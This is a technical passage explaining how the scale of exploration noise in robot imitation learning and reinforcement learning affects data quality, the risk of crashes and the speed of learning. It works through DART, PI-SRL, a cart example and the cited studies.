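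DART treats every disagreement between learner and expert as a mistake, which is a problem when the expert has more than one good option. Oh, Sasaki and colleagues studied a robot arm that sweeps objects off a table in *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021). If the teacher sometimes goes for the left object first and sometimes for the right, a learner that can represent only one action per state aims between them. More demonstrations don't reduce that error, so the computed noise stays excessive, and Oh and colleagues warn that it may be unsafe. Their method lets the learner represent several alternative actions for each state and estimates the noise together with the policy. With a human teacher and ten demonstrations on a real arm, it succeeded in 91% of tests, compared with 51% for the same kind of policy without noise. The single-action policies succeeded in 18% with noise and 7% without.

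### Why plain noise can be enough

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, ask which states a learner needs to see, and conclude that the noise doesn't have to resemble the learner's errors. They start from an earlier result by Simchowitz and colleagues, which shows that for some systems that are unstable without control, any algorithm trained only on undisturbed expert demonstrations will make errors that grow exponentially with episode length. Preventing this in every case requires changing the demonstrations, because no change to the network or the training is enough.

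Their analysis assumes deterministic dynamics and an expert whose action depends only on the current state. The dynamics and policies must also be smooth, meaning their slopes change gradually from one state to the next. The main assumption is that the expert recovers from disturbances. If two runs under the expert's control differ by a push, that difference must shrink by at least a factor ρ < 1 per step, up to a constant. The unstable cart satisfies this with ρ = 0.9 because the assumption applies to the cart under its expert's control.

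Undisturbed demonstrations give the expert's action at points along a path. They may not show how that action changes when the state moves off the path, which determines whether an error shrinks or grows. The learner doesn't need this information for every direction, because its errors enter the system through its actions, just as noise does. To a first approximation, both push the state in the same directions. The state covariance from the previous section, which measures how far noise spreads the state in each direction, therefore also indicates where the learner's errors will accumulate. Noise supplies the most data where errors grow most. In directions that noise hardly excites, errors stay small, so the learner can be less accurate there. For the same reason, their result doesn't require the noise to reach every state variable, as older control theory would.

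The resulting theorem concerns a dataset in which half the trajectories have noise and half don't, all with clean labels:

trajectory error ≤ constant × (T/σ²) × regression error

The regression error is the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's actions, summed over a demonstration. The trajectory error is the sum of squared differences in state and action when the learner and expert each run on their own from the same start, capped at 1 per step. The bound now grows linearly with the episode length T instead of exponentially. The factor 1/σ² appears for the same reason as in the cart example, where a given fitting error allowed a larger slope error when the noise was small. Doubling σ cuts the bound to a quarter if the regression error stays the same, although in practice a wider range of states may be harder to fit. The bound holds only up to a maximum σ, which depends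 on how smooth the system and the policies are. Under a mild extra condition, T and σ appear only in a term with the square of the regression error in a finer version of the bound, so the choice of σ matters less as the fit improves.

The undisturbed half of the data guards against a subtler error. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a system that follows x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t and an expert that plays a = −x. Undisturbed, the expert reaches zero in one step and stays there. With noise, it lands at a new random point around zero at each step, and in high dimensions nearly all these points are roughly σ from zero. The noisy data therefore contain no example at zero, where the learner will spend most of its time. The learner can be wrong there by an amount proportional to σ², an error that the noisy data would not reveal but a single undisturbed trajectory would.

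The best σ depends on whether the data include undisturbed trajectories. For purely noisy data, Zhang and colleagues derive a bound with two terms, one proportional to the regression error divided by σ² and the other to σ² itself. The best σ is then proportional to the fourth root of the regression error, so it should shrink as the learner improves. DART's noise also shrinks, since it follows the learner's errors. Adding undisturbed trajectories removes the second term, and Zhang and colleagues then recommend noise as large as smoothness permits.

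Their experiments mostly agree. They trained on the half-cheetah and the humanoid with episodes of 300 steps, five learners per setting, and noise drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius σ instead of a Gaussian. (The theory covers bounded noise in general, so a Gaussian cut off at some maximum would also qualify.) On the half-cheetah, performance improved as σ rose from 0 to 1, and the best setting did about as well as DAgger and DART, although all its data came from a single round. A radius of 1 is sizeable, about 0.4 in each of six action components that range from −1 to 1. At that scale, learners that copied the executed actions failed catastrophically. The share of undisturbed trajectories mattered little once there were enough noisy ones, so an even split is convenient but not critical. On the humanoid, plain noise was more reliable than either iterative method.

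Many current robot policies predict a chunk of several actions from one observation and execute them without a new observation. Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially, even without noise, if the system is stable by itself, such as a robot arm whose low-level controller tracks commanded positions. On the half-cheetah, which lacks such a controller, chunking failed badly. Noise and chunking can also interfere with each other. In a noisy demonstration, the expert's tenth action responds to nine pushes that came after the learner's last observation, so that part of the label is effectively random to a learner that predicts ten actions at once.

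### Calibration without a noisy demonstration

DART needs an expert who can keep working while noise perturbs the robot, and if α was a poor guess, all the demonstrations have to be collected again. Wang and Kantor's Policy-Calibrated DAgger does both the estimation and the perturbation in software. It builds on a variant of DAgger in which the expert takes over only when the robot is heading toward failure, and no noise is added during these interventions.

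The learner is a diffusion policy, a network that produces an action by starting from random numbers and removing noise in steps. To estimate the shape of the noise, the method feeds the policy the observations from recorded interventions and compares its predictions with what the expert did next. This gives Σ̂, as in DART, without any simulated runs. Estimating the size does require simulated runs. In these, the method blends the expert's actions with the policy's, because a policy acting alone may pass an obstacle on the other side from the expert, and the distance between two good routes isn't an error. To make a blend, the method takes the expert's action, adds part of the diffusion noise, and has the policy remove it. With little noise the result stays near the expert's action, and with more it moves towards the policy's own choice. The method runs 13 blends, measures how far each settles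 from the expert's path, and extrapolates to the policy acting alone. The square of that extrapolated distance replaces α/T in DART's formula.

The method then displaces recorded states by Gaussian noise of this size and computes a smooth path from each displaced state back to the expert's trajectory. That path is the label, so nobody has to demonstrate the recovery. Wang and Kantor tested this on a simulated three-link arm that reaches between obstacles. Plain cloning succeeded 68.0% of the time. The table gives success rates after one and after five rounds of interventions, with σ in units of a joint's median movement per step:

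| Noise on the recorded interventions | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 87.3% |
| σ = 2 | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| σ = 4 | 82.7% | 89.2% |
| σ = 8 | 83.9% | 87.1% |
| σ = 16 | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Calibrated | 82.0% | 89.3% |

The calibrated noise gained 2.8 points on average over no noise and came within 2 points of the best fixed σ without a search. These gains are modest, and a fixed σ of 4 would have done as well. In a photorealistic simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever, the method scored 68.8% after one round, compared with 57.4% for interventions alone. After two rounds the figures were 63.4% and 58.1%, a difference smaller than its statistical uncertainty. The expert in both tasks was a path planner, so the claim that the method spares human teachers has not yet been tested with people.

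In all five repetitions in the table, the best σ fell from between 8 and 16 in the first round to between 2 and 4 by the fourth. This agrees with DART's shrinking noise, even though the training data included undisturbed demonstrations, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. A likely reason is the clutter. Next to an obstacle, a small change of position can require a completely different action, so the smoothness that permits large noise is missing. Zhang and colleagues' advice seems the better starting point for a robot in open space, but in a narrow passage the noise probably has to shrink as the learner improves.

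Displacing recorded states has another weakness when the policy works from camera images. In the engine task, Wang and Kantor moved the joint positions but reused the original image, so the image no longer matched the arm. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, avoid such mismatches by training a generative model on observations and actions together. The model produces new pairs in which the action suits the observation, and the policy trains on equal amounts of real and generated data. On simulated manipulation tasks, their method was more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts from the same start than either an ordinary diffusion policy or posterior behavioural cloning, which perturbs only the action labels. Its average success rate matched or exceeded the ordinary policy's. However, they aim to preserve varied behaviour for later training, not to teach recovery.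 The generative model learns from the same demonstrations as the policy, so it can fill gaps between them but has no information about what the expert would do far outside them.

### What noisy demonstrations cost

An algorithmic expert gives the same action in the same state, regardless of the noise. DART's analysis assumes this consistency, but Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for people. A person reacts perhaps a fifth of a second late, so at thirty commands a second, the recorded correction is a response to the state six steps earlier. The mismatch gets worse as the noise moves the robot faster. Teachers may also tense up, or slow down to stay safe. Zhang and colleagues' theory favours noise of equal size in all directions, but they caution that such noise may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots.

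The noise can also make the expert fail. On the humanoid, episodes ended early when the robot fell, so Zhang and colleagues chose the largest noise level such that the demonstrations still yielded 80% of the possible time steps. A real humanoid would need repairs after such falls, unlike a simulated one.

Even a harmless failure yields poor data, because a label is useful only if the expert can still recover. Suppose the unstable cart's motor can push by at most 0.15 per step. Beyond x = 0.75, no policy can bring the cart back. At x = 0.8, the expert pushes inward as hard as it can, and the cart still moves out to 0.81 and then to 0.822. Examples from this region show the expert's actions correctly, but they use up data and network capacity on states where no action helps. Oh and colleagues discarded simulated demonstrations that failed and repeated them. This removes the unrecoverable states,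 but it also removes some difficult states from which the expert could have recovered.

This kind of noise also cannot make the learner better than its teacher. Some of the random pushes will happen to improve on the expert's action. Reinforcement learning would search for those pushes, but an imitator can't identify them because the recording leaves out the pushes and contains no reward. If the expert moves the cart 10% of the way to the middle each step when 50% would be better, perfect training on noisy demonstrations produces a learner that also moves it 10%.

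## How does the standard deviation control the risk of failure?

When noise made their simulated humanoid fall during demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues lowered σ until it stayed upright for enough of each episode. On a real robot, finding that limit by trial and error would mean a repair after every fall, so an engineer needs to estimate the risk before adding noise. The noisy policy's average performance is a poor guide to this risk because it declines gradually as σ grows, while the chance of a crash can rise from almost zero to near certainty over the same range.

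### Average cost grows with the square of the noise

Take a policy whose return changes smoothly when its actions change. For small σ, a second-order expansion gives

J_σ ≈ J_0 + ½ σ² tr(H)

where J_0 and J_σ are again the expected returns without and with noise, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the return with respect to the perturbations. There is no term proportional to σ because positive and negative perturbations are equally likely, so their first-order effects cancel. At an optimum the return curves downward, tr(H) is negative, and noise lowers the return in proportion to σ². *OffCon³* (2021) uses this expansion to argue that the noisy return can realistically only fall short of the noise-free one. That is right near an optimum, but a policy stuck just short of a reward can gain from noise, because there the return curves upward. (The bound that Montenegro and colleagues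 proved is proportional to σ instead, because it also has to cover returns with sharp corners.)

For linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the square law holds exactly at every σ. Let each step cost xᵀQx + aᵀRa, where Q penalises deviations of the state and R penalises effort, and let the policy be linear feedback plus noise. Choose P so that xᵀPx is the total cost from state x onwards when nothing further disturbs the system. A perturbation ε costs εᵀRε in effort straight away. It also shifts the next state by Bε, which adds (Bε)ᵀP(Bε) over the steps that follow. The remaining terms average to zero because the noise is independent of the state, so the average added cost per step is

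σ² tr(R + BᵀPB)

The same two terms appear in *Rate-matching the regret lower-bound in the linear quadratic regulator with unknown dynamics* (2022). *Logarithmic Regret in Adaptive Control of Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator Systems* (2022) derives the term with P by treating exploration noise as an additional external disturbance. Each action dimension adds to the trace, so the bound in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020) grows in proportion to both σ² and the number of action dimensions.

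For the cart on its short track, suppose the penalty at each step is x², with no penalty for effort. Then P = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, and exploration noise adds 0.053 to the average penalty per step at σ = 0.1 and four times as much, 0.21, at σ = 0.2. Outside disturbances add 0.013 in both cases, so the mean squared position rises from 0.066 to 0.224, a factor of 3.4.

### The chance of a crash grows much faster

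The ends of the track are at −1 and 1. At σ = 0.1, the standard deviation of x is 0.26, so the ends are 3.9 standard deviations from the middle. At σ = 0.2, they are 2.1 standard deviations away. If the cart could roll past the ends, it would be beyond them about 0.0001 of the time at σ = 0.1 and 0.035 of the time at σ = 0.2, roughly 350 times as much. The ratio is this large because a Gaussian density z standard deviations from the mean is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so when z is large, a modest change in z changes the density by a large factor.

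In reality the first crossing is a crash. The last two columns of this table are approximations for a cart that starts in the middle and takes thirty steps a second:

| σ | Standard deviation of x | Share of time beyond the ends | Chance of a crash within 150 steps | Average time to a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 7 in 10¹⁰ | under 1 in 10 million | about 2 years |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | about 10 minutes |
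| 0.2 | 0.47 | 1 in 29 | about 80% | about 3 seconds |

The cart would crash every ten minutes on average at σ = 0.1, but at σ = 0.05 it would almost certainly run for a whole day without crashing and lose little accuracy. An engineer who tested only σ = 0.05 could therefore wrongly conclude that doubling it was safe.

Extrapolating the average return more carefully wouldn't help either. With no outside disturbances, the factor exp(−0.095/σ²) governs the chance of a crash. All derivatives of this factor are zero at σ = 0, so an expansion of the return in powers of σ contains no contribution from crashes, however many terms it includes.

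Jung (2012), in *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes*, gives the general result for linear systems. Let V be the long-run variance of some combination of the state variables, scaled so that failure happens when its size reaches 1. As the noise shrinks, the mean time to failure grows like exp(1/(2V)). Jung also derives a bound that holds at any noise level for a system that starts at the centre:

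P(failure within N steps) ≤ 2N exp(−1/(2V))

For the cart at σ = 0.1 and N = 150, this bound gives a risk of 15%, although the true risk is about 0.8%. At σ = 0.2 the bound exceeds 1 and is useless, but at σ = 0.05 it guarantees a risk below 2 in a million. It is handy for a quick check because it requires only the variance, which can be computed from A, B and σ.

### A run of small pushes is the likeliest way to crash

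According to the proof in Jung, the most likely sequence of pushes that takes the cart to the boundary without outside disturbances is a run in the same direction that slowly gets stronger, ending with …, 0.154, 0.171 and 0.19. At σ = 0.1, the largest of these is only 1.9σ. Reaching the boundary from the middle of the track in a single push would take a push of 1, or 10σ, which practically never happens. The larger the sum of the squared pushes, the less likely the sequence, and this sum is 0.19 for the run, compared with 1 for the single push.

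Cutting off extreme draws therefore gives little protection. If the software discarded every perturbation larger than 2σ, it would still allow the whole sequence. A steady push of 0.2 would take the cart towards x = 2, far beyond the end of the track.

Yan (2026) explains in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory* why nonlinear systems behave similarly. For the state to escape from a stable region, the noise has to push it against the dynamics that normally pull it back. The probability of a given escape path is roughly exp(−S/σ²), where S measures how hard and for how long the noise has to push. As σ shrinks, nearly all escapes follow the path with the smallest S.

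The smallest S can't be inferred from how quickly a system recovers from a small push. Yan simulates an ecosystem with two stable states. Small deviations decay about twice as fast near one of them, but the system spends over 64% of its time near the other. For the same reason, a linear calculation around a walking robot's normal gait may overestimate its safety if the robot recovers quickly from small pushes but has only a short way to go before it falls. The theory describes the limit of weak noise, and Yan notes that the ecosystem simulation uses stronger noise. Exploration noise will often be stronger too, so the theory is better for understanding how the risk changes with σ than for predicting an exact number of crashes.

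### Distance, time, dimensions and other noise

The ratio of σ to the distance from failure matters more than σ itself. If σ rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the ends would have to move out from 1 to about 1.84 for the cart to be beyond them as rarely as before. A robot can therefore safely use a larger σ in an open field than in a corridor.

Risk also accumulates over time. At 0.8% per episode, the cart is more likely than not to crash at least once in 100 episodes, and over 1,000 episodes it would crash about eight times. But the risk depends so steeply on σ that lowering σ from 0.1 to 0.084 makes the average time to a crash about ten times longer.

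The effect of additional action dimensions on risk depends on whether their noise acts on the same object. If four motors push the same cart, each with independent noise at σ = 0.1, the combined noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the cart crashes within about three seconds on average. Four separate carts with one motor each have a total risk of only about 3% per episode. The average cost from exploration, summed over the four carts, is the same as for the single cart, so the cost formula doesn't show this difference in risk. Most robots are between these two cases, since several joints can contribute to the same fall.

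Exploration noise adds to the noise already in the system. If the cart's outside disturbances had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.05, the cart would spend 0.2% of its time beyond the ends at σ = 0.1, about twenty times as much as before. Correlation has an even larger effect. With AR(1) noise at ρ = 0.9 and the same σ of 0.1, the share is 16%. A scale that was safe with white noise in a quiet laboratory may therefore be unsafe outdoors or with a different type of noise.

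Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance*, combine distance and existing noise in a rule that limits the exploration noise at each step. For the right-hand end of the cart's track, the rule amounts to

√(σ² + 0.05²) ≤ (1 − 0.9x − m)/z

where m allows for errors in the linear model, and z is the number of standard deviations that the required probability calls for. For a 99.9% chance of staying below the end at the next step, z is 3.09. With m = 0, the largest permitted σ is 0.32 in the middle of the track, 0.17 at x = 0.5 and 0.08 at x = 0.8. At x = 0.95 the outside disturbance alone uses up the whole allowance. The method then switches the noise off and applies a cautious action that an engineer has worked out beforehand.

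Okawa and colleagues tested the rule with DDPG on a simulated pendulum and a simulated robot arm, each with limits on its speed, over ten runs of 100 episodes. An earlier version that ignored disturbances also learned, but only the new version met the required probability at every step. That probability applies to each step separately. If a robot has an independent 0.1% chance of failing at each of 150 steps, it fails in 14% of episodes. Calculating a safe σ with the rule also requires a linear model, a bound on its errors, and the distribution of the disturbances.

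### PI-SRL: noise only in familiar states

A robot can also judge danger by how unfamiliar its situation is, which doesn't require a model of the dynamics. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, based the algorithm PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning) on this idea. It tries to improve a baseline policy by adding Gaussian noise to its actions. They define the noise's standard deviation, σ, as the risk parameter, because larger values make the algorithm more likely to reach distant unknown states, and hence failure states.

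The learned policy is a list of cases, called the case base. Each case consists of a state, an action and an estimate of the return from that state. To choose an action, the program finds the stored state closest to the current one by Euclidean distance. If the distance between them is within a threshold θ, the current state counts as known and the program uses the stored action. Otherwise the state counts as unknown. The program's measure of risk is 1 for every unknown state and 0 for every known one.

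In the first stage, PI-SRL clones the baseline policy. The case base starts empty, so the baseline chooses every action at first. Whenever the robot is in an unknown state, the baseline acts and the program stores the state and action. In known states, the robot uses the stored actions. As in DAgger, the data therefore come from states that the clone itself reaches. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between successive states in a run of the baseline. When the case base grows too large, the program deletes the least-used cases. Storing everything the baseline did worked much worse on their helicopter task. After 100 episodes and 600,000 stored cases, that clone still crashed continuously because of compounding error.

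Before the second stage, the program runs the clone and averages the returns that follow each stored state to estimate its value. It then tries to improve the policy, one episode at a time:

1. In a known state, the robot executes the stored action plus Gaussian noise of scale σ. In an unknown state, it executes the baseline's action without noise.
2. After the episode, the program compares the total reward with that of the best episode so far. If it is more than 5% worse, the program leaves the case base unchanged.
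3. After a good enough episode, the program goes through the known states and computes δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) for each. This quantity, the temporal-difference error, is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value the program had expected. If δ is positive, the noisy action replaces the stored one, and the value estimate rises by a fraction of δ.
4. Unknown states from the same episode join the case base, together with the baseline's actions and the returns that followed them.

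Because a successful noisy action replaces the old one, σ sets the size of the learning steps as well as the risk. A single lucky outcome can replace an action with a worse one. In the car-parking task, an ordinary step earns −0.1 and the experiment adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each reward, so the sign of δ often depends on chance. Accepting only good episodes helps, but in a random environment a good episode may also have been lucky.

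### Four tasks with very different noise scales

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks and averaged results over ten runs for each setting. They started with a very small σ and raised it tenfold at each step, so the best values below are only rough.

| Task | State and action variables | What counts as failure | Episodes per run | σ with the best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
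| Car parking | 3 and 1 | hitting a wall or the obstacle | 500 | 0.09 |
| Pole-balancing | 4 and 1 | pole tilts more than 12° or cart leaves the track | 12,000 | 0.00009 |
| Helicopter hovering | 12 and 4 | crash | 5,000 | 0.009 |
| Business simulator | 12 and 10 | bankruptcy | 100 | 90 |

In the parking task, the program steers a car into a garage at constant speed. The baseline policy takes the long way round an obstacle and earns a reward of 4.75 per trial. At σ = 0.0009, the car never hit anything in ten runs of 500 trials, but its performance barely improved. This is fairly strong evidence of a low collision rate, below about 0.06% with 95% confidence if the trials were independent and equally risky. At σ = 0.09, the total reward over 500 trials was the highest, at 3,053, or 6.1 per trial, and the car had 78.8 collisions on average, about one in every six trials. At σ = 0.9, there were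 many more collisions and the reward was lower.

The simulated steering already had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, separate from the exploration noise. Adding σ = 0.0009 raises the total noise by less than a hundredth of one per cent, so it's no surprise that the car stayed as safe as before. Adding σ = 0.09 raises the total to about 0.135. That 35% increase could cause many more collisions by the reasoning above, but the policy also changed. As it improved, the car first cut closer to the obstacle and later found a shorter route on its other side. Some of the 78.8 collisions probably happened because these better routes left less room for error. The experiment measures only the combined effect of noisier actions and a changed policy.

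In pole-balancing, the policy moved away from danger as it learned. The reward was highest with the pole upright and the cart in the middle, so the policy learned to stay near those states. With the standard deviation σ fixed at 0.00009, there were 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the remaining 8,000, so the failure rate fell by more than half although the noise stayed the same. Raising σ to 0.0009 produced more failures and a lower return.

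The helicopter had to hover near a fixed point for 6,000 steps in wind. It crashed if, for example, it strayed more than 20 metres from the target or tilted more than 30° from its target orientation. There were no crashes at σ = 0, 0.00009 or 0.0009. At σ = 0.0009, the total return over 5,000 episodes was −18.01 × 10⁷, or about −36,000 per episode. The original baseline scored about −78,000 per episode and its clone −85,000, so the learner more than halved the penalty without a crash in 50,000 simulated episodes. Raising σ to 0.009 improved the total return to −7.57 × 10⁷ but caused some crashes. García and Fernández describe the crash-free results as quite weak, but the result at σ = 0.0009 may well be the better one when a crash would destroy an expensive helicopter.

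In the helicopter task, the evolutionary algorithm that had won that event at a 2009 reinforcement learning competition had a return of −7.13 × 10⁷, slightly better than PI-SRL's, but crashed significantly more often. All its crashes came early in training, whereas PI-SRL's came later. In the other three tasks, PI-SRL at its best σ had a higher total return and fewer failures. A second comparison method, by Geibel and Wysotzki, learned to predict the probability of failure and traded it off against return. It needed many failures before its predictions were useful, and the business simulator produced too few bankruptcies for it to learn from.

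The simulator puts the learner in charge of a company that competes with five others. The learner sets ten quantities, including the selling price and the advertising budget, over 52 rounds, and the company goes bankrupt if its losses exceed 10% of its net assets. There were no bankruptcies at σ = 0, 0.9 or 9. The best return came at σ = 90, with a few bankruptcies, and σ = 900 gave a lower return and more bankruptcies. The best σ here is a million times the best value for pole-balancing, mainly because the actions are in different units. A value of σ from one task therefore has to be converted, for instance into a fraction of the action's normal range, before it can be used in another.

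The paper's verbal risk labels make its results harder to compare. In the parking task, it labels σ = 0.0009 "low" risk in one place and "medium" in another. In pole-balancing, it labels the same number "very high" risk, which makes some sense because the units differ. The numbers and failure counts are a better guide than the labels.

### What the protection depends on

PI-SRL controls only the noise it adds itself. García and Fernández demonstrated this by setting σ to 0 and raising the random steering errors in the car-parking task from 0.1 to 0.3. With a case base that had previously produced no collisions, the car now hit the wall continually. With still larger errors, every episode ended in a collision. The return rose slightly, because the errors took the car into unknown states where the program could store more of the baseline's actions. But the program couldn't learn from the errors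 themselves, because it couldn't detect which action the car had actually executed and so had no better action to store.

Further runs on the helicopter task, all at σ = 0.009, started from case bases of different quality. A near-optimal case base stayed about as good or improved slightly. Starting from a case base that led to occasional crashes still produced a near-optimal policy, but with more crashes along the way. A case base that led to crashes in nearly every episode improved somewhat and then stopped improving. Learning is therefore still possible from a poor start, but such a start defeats the baseline policy's purpose of avoiding crashes.

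The method assumes that nearby states call for similar actions and that similar actions have similar effects. These assumptions are reasonable in open space but can fail next to an obstacle, as with Wang and Kantor's simulated arm. García and Fernández acknowledge that PI-SRL would often enter failure states while exploring if those states began right where the known states end. They suggest lowering σ near failure states as future work.

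Euclidean distance is also a crude measure of familiarity. Unless someone rescales the variables, a difference of 0.3 metres counts as much as one of 0.3 radians, or 17°. For the hovering helicopter, 0.3 metres is harmless, but 17° is more than halfway to a crash. García and Fernández chose tasks in which Euclidean distance had already worked for others, so their results can't show how often it would fail elsewhere. The number of cases is another limit, as the helicopter needed an allowance of nearly 50,000. Many current policies also take camera images with thousands of pixels as input, and the distance between two images has little to do with how dangerous the situations are.

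Finally, the baseline has to be able to recover the robot from wherever the noise has taken it. Suppose the cart's positions up to x = 0.4 are known and the noise is switched off beyond them. The policy's own correction moves the cart from 0.4 to 0.36, so crashing in a single step takes a push of more than 0.64. At σ = 0.1 the chance of such a push, including the outside disturbance, is about 1 in 190 million, so a cart that leaves the known positions almost always lands where the baseline can bring it back. At σ = 0.2 the chance is about 1 in 1,000, and the baseline can't act before such a crash. Switching the noise off in unknown states can therefore make a small σ much safer than the earlier table suggests, but it helps less with a large one.

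Even for a small σ, this protection weakens as learning proceeds. If the cart reaches x = 0.5 in a good episode and recovers, the program adds that position to the case base. The next time the cart is there, the program will add noise to its action. Each successful recovery moves the region with noise closer to the end of the track, unless the program later deletes the outer cases because it rarely uses them. The reward hid this problem in pole-balancing and on the helicopter by drawing the policy away from danger, but in the parking task it drew the policy toward danger.

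*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated legged robots with a separate recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region. Compared with standard PPO, this method cut falls during training by a factor of about 255 on the half-cheetah, but only 43 on a four-legged robot called Ant. On Ant, 8.7% of recovery attempts ended in a fall, over 40 times the rate on the half-cheetah. If a larger σ makes Ant leave its safe region more often, and the recovery controller succeeds as often as before, about one in eleven of those extra excursions will end in a fall.

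## How does the noise scale affect the speed of learning?

A smaller σ makes each step safer, but the learner then needs more steps to learn the same thing. The robot crashes fewer times in total only if the risk per step falls by a larger factor than the number of steps grows.

### Less noise takes more steps

Suppose the learner wants to measure b, the strength with which an action moves the cart. It knows every ε_t it added, so it can plot x_{t+1} − 0.9x_t against ε_t and fit a line, whose slope is its estimate of b. The outside disturbances, with their standard deviation of 0.05, scatter the points around the line. If the ε_t are all close to zero, lines with very different slopes fit the points about equally well. After N steps, the standard error of the slope is

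0.05/(σ√N)

The learner needs 25/σ² steps to bring this down to 0.01. That is 2,500 steps at σ = 0.1 and 625 at σ = 0.2, so doubling the noise cuts the number of steps to a quarter.

Linear systems with many state variables follow the same pattern. According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio and to the square of the permitted error. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear System Identification from a Finite Set* (2024) shows that when a learner has to pick the true system from a list of candidates, the ratio of σ to the size of the disturbances determines how much the noise helps. A robot that faces smaller disturbances can therefore learn as fast with less noise. Disturbances can also help the learner, because they move the system too. The bound on learning time in *High Effort, Low Gain*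 (2025) includes a contribution from the disturbances that remains even with no input. However, disturbances don't help the learner identify b, which requires noise on the actions.

On the short track, learning with less noise takes longer but causes fewer crashes. If the cart is returned to the middle after each crash, it crashes an average of about 0.13 times while measuring b at σ = 0.1, and about 7 times at σ = 0.2. If it could instead roll past the ends of the track, it would spend an average of 0.24 steps beyond them at σ = 0.1 and about 22 at σ = 0.2. Halving the noise quadruples the number of steps needed to measure b, but it cuts the chance of a crash at each step by a factor of about 200.

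The comparison can reverse if the current policy already fails for reasons unrelated to the noise. Suppose that a shifting load sometimes knocks the cart off its track, and that the learner can prevent this only once it knows b. The slow learner then has to live with the unimproved policy for longer:

| σ | Steps to measure b | Crashes from noise | All crashes, with one knock per 1,000 steps | All crashes, with one knock per 100 steps |
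|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10,000 | almost 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 0.13 | 2.6 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 625 | 7 | 7 | 13 |

The smallest noise in the table is best when the baseline policy is safe and there is enough time. If the policy fails every hundred steps even without noise, the largest noise is best, even though it causes half the crashes.

### Why gradient estimates get worse

The cart's learner had a model with one unknown number. A policy-gradient method has no such model and must work out from the returns alone which way to move the mean action. Take a task that lasts a single step, and suppose that near the mean action the return is

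R = R₀ + gε + u

Here g is the slope the learner wants to know and ε is the noise it added. The term u, with standard deviation v, is all the randomness in the return that has nothing to do with ε. From one attempt, the learner estimates g as (R − c)ε/σ², where c is a constant, usually an average of past returns. (The literature calls c a baseline, but it has no connection with a baseline policy.) The estimate equals g on average, whatever σ is. Its variance is

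((R₀ − c)² + v²)/σ² + 2g²

A good choice of c removes the first term in the bracket. The second remains, and dividing it by σ² makes it very large when the noise is small. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (Na and Lee, 2026) shows that as σ shrinks to zero, the average of such an estimator approaches the gradient of the noiseless policy. Very small noise therefore gives the right gradient on average, but the learner may need an impractical number of attempts to estimate it accurately.

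For example, suppose g = v = 1 and c = R₀. If the learner averages 100 attempts, its estimate has the wrong sign about 31% of the time at σ = 0.05, 16% at σ = 0.1 and 3% at σ = 0.2. A larger σ lowers the update risk but raises the failure risk. If more crashes are unacceptable, the learner can collect more data instead. At σ = 0.1, the learner needs about 380 attempts to match the accuracy of 100 attempts at σ = 0.2.

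*Analysis and Improvement of Policy Gradient Estimation* (Zhao, Hachiya and colleagues, 2011) proves the corresponding result for whole episodes. For a Gaussian policy whose mean is linear in the state, the variance of the gradient estimate from N episodes is at most a constant divided by Nσ². The constant grows with the length of the episode, because each step adds another random draw. Without the baseline c, the variance also has a lower bound proportional to 1/(Nσ²). This lower bound is informative only when all rewards are positive and don't vary too much, but in that case this estimator's variance must grow as σ shrinks.

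Their experiment shows how much the constant matters. In a simple task with rewards between 1 and 2, they estimated gradients from 100 episodes at a time, always with σ = 1. For episodes of 50 steps, the best choice of c cut the variance from 188 to 0.55. Drawing the noise only once per episode, and adding it to the policy's weights instead of its actions, cut it further to 0.085. Both changes had a larger effect than a doubling of σ, which would divide the variance by about four, and neither requires larger perturbations of the actions. (Noise on the weights does perturb the actions, but by an amount that depends on the state.)

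Roberts and Tedrake (2008), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found that the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient estimate predicts long-term learning performance well. They worked mainly with an algorithm that perturbs the controller's weights.

DDPG and TD3 avoid dividing by σ² because they take the gradient from a critic. However, a critic has to learn its slope from the actions in its data. If these all lie in a narrow band around the policy's choice, the slope is as hard to determine as b was for the cart. Na and Lee also point out that the usual training optimizes a critic's values for accuracy without directly constraining its slope.

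### Noise smooths the objective

Noise would affect learning even if the learner could compute gradients exactly, because it changes the function that the learner maximizes. Suppose a robot pushes a box along a table. The action is the distance, and the reward equals the distance, or 0 if the box falls off the far edge, at a distance of 1. A noisy policy's expected reward is the average over all the pushes it might make. As the intended distance increases, this average rises, levels off some way before the edge, and then falls gradually rather than dropping suddenly.

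The gradual fall helps a learner whose mean push sends the box off the table. If the mean push is 1.05, the reward without noise is 0 and stays 0 for slightly longer or shorter pushes, so there is no slope to follow. With σ = 0.1, about 31% of pushes leave the box on the table, and the learner discovers that it should push less. With σ = 0.01, only about one push in 3.5 million leaves the box on the table.

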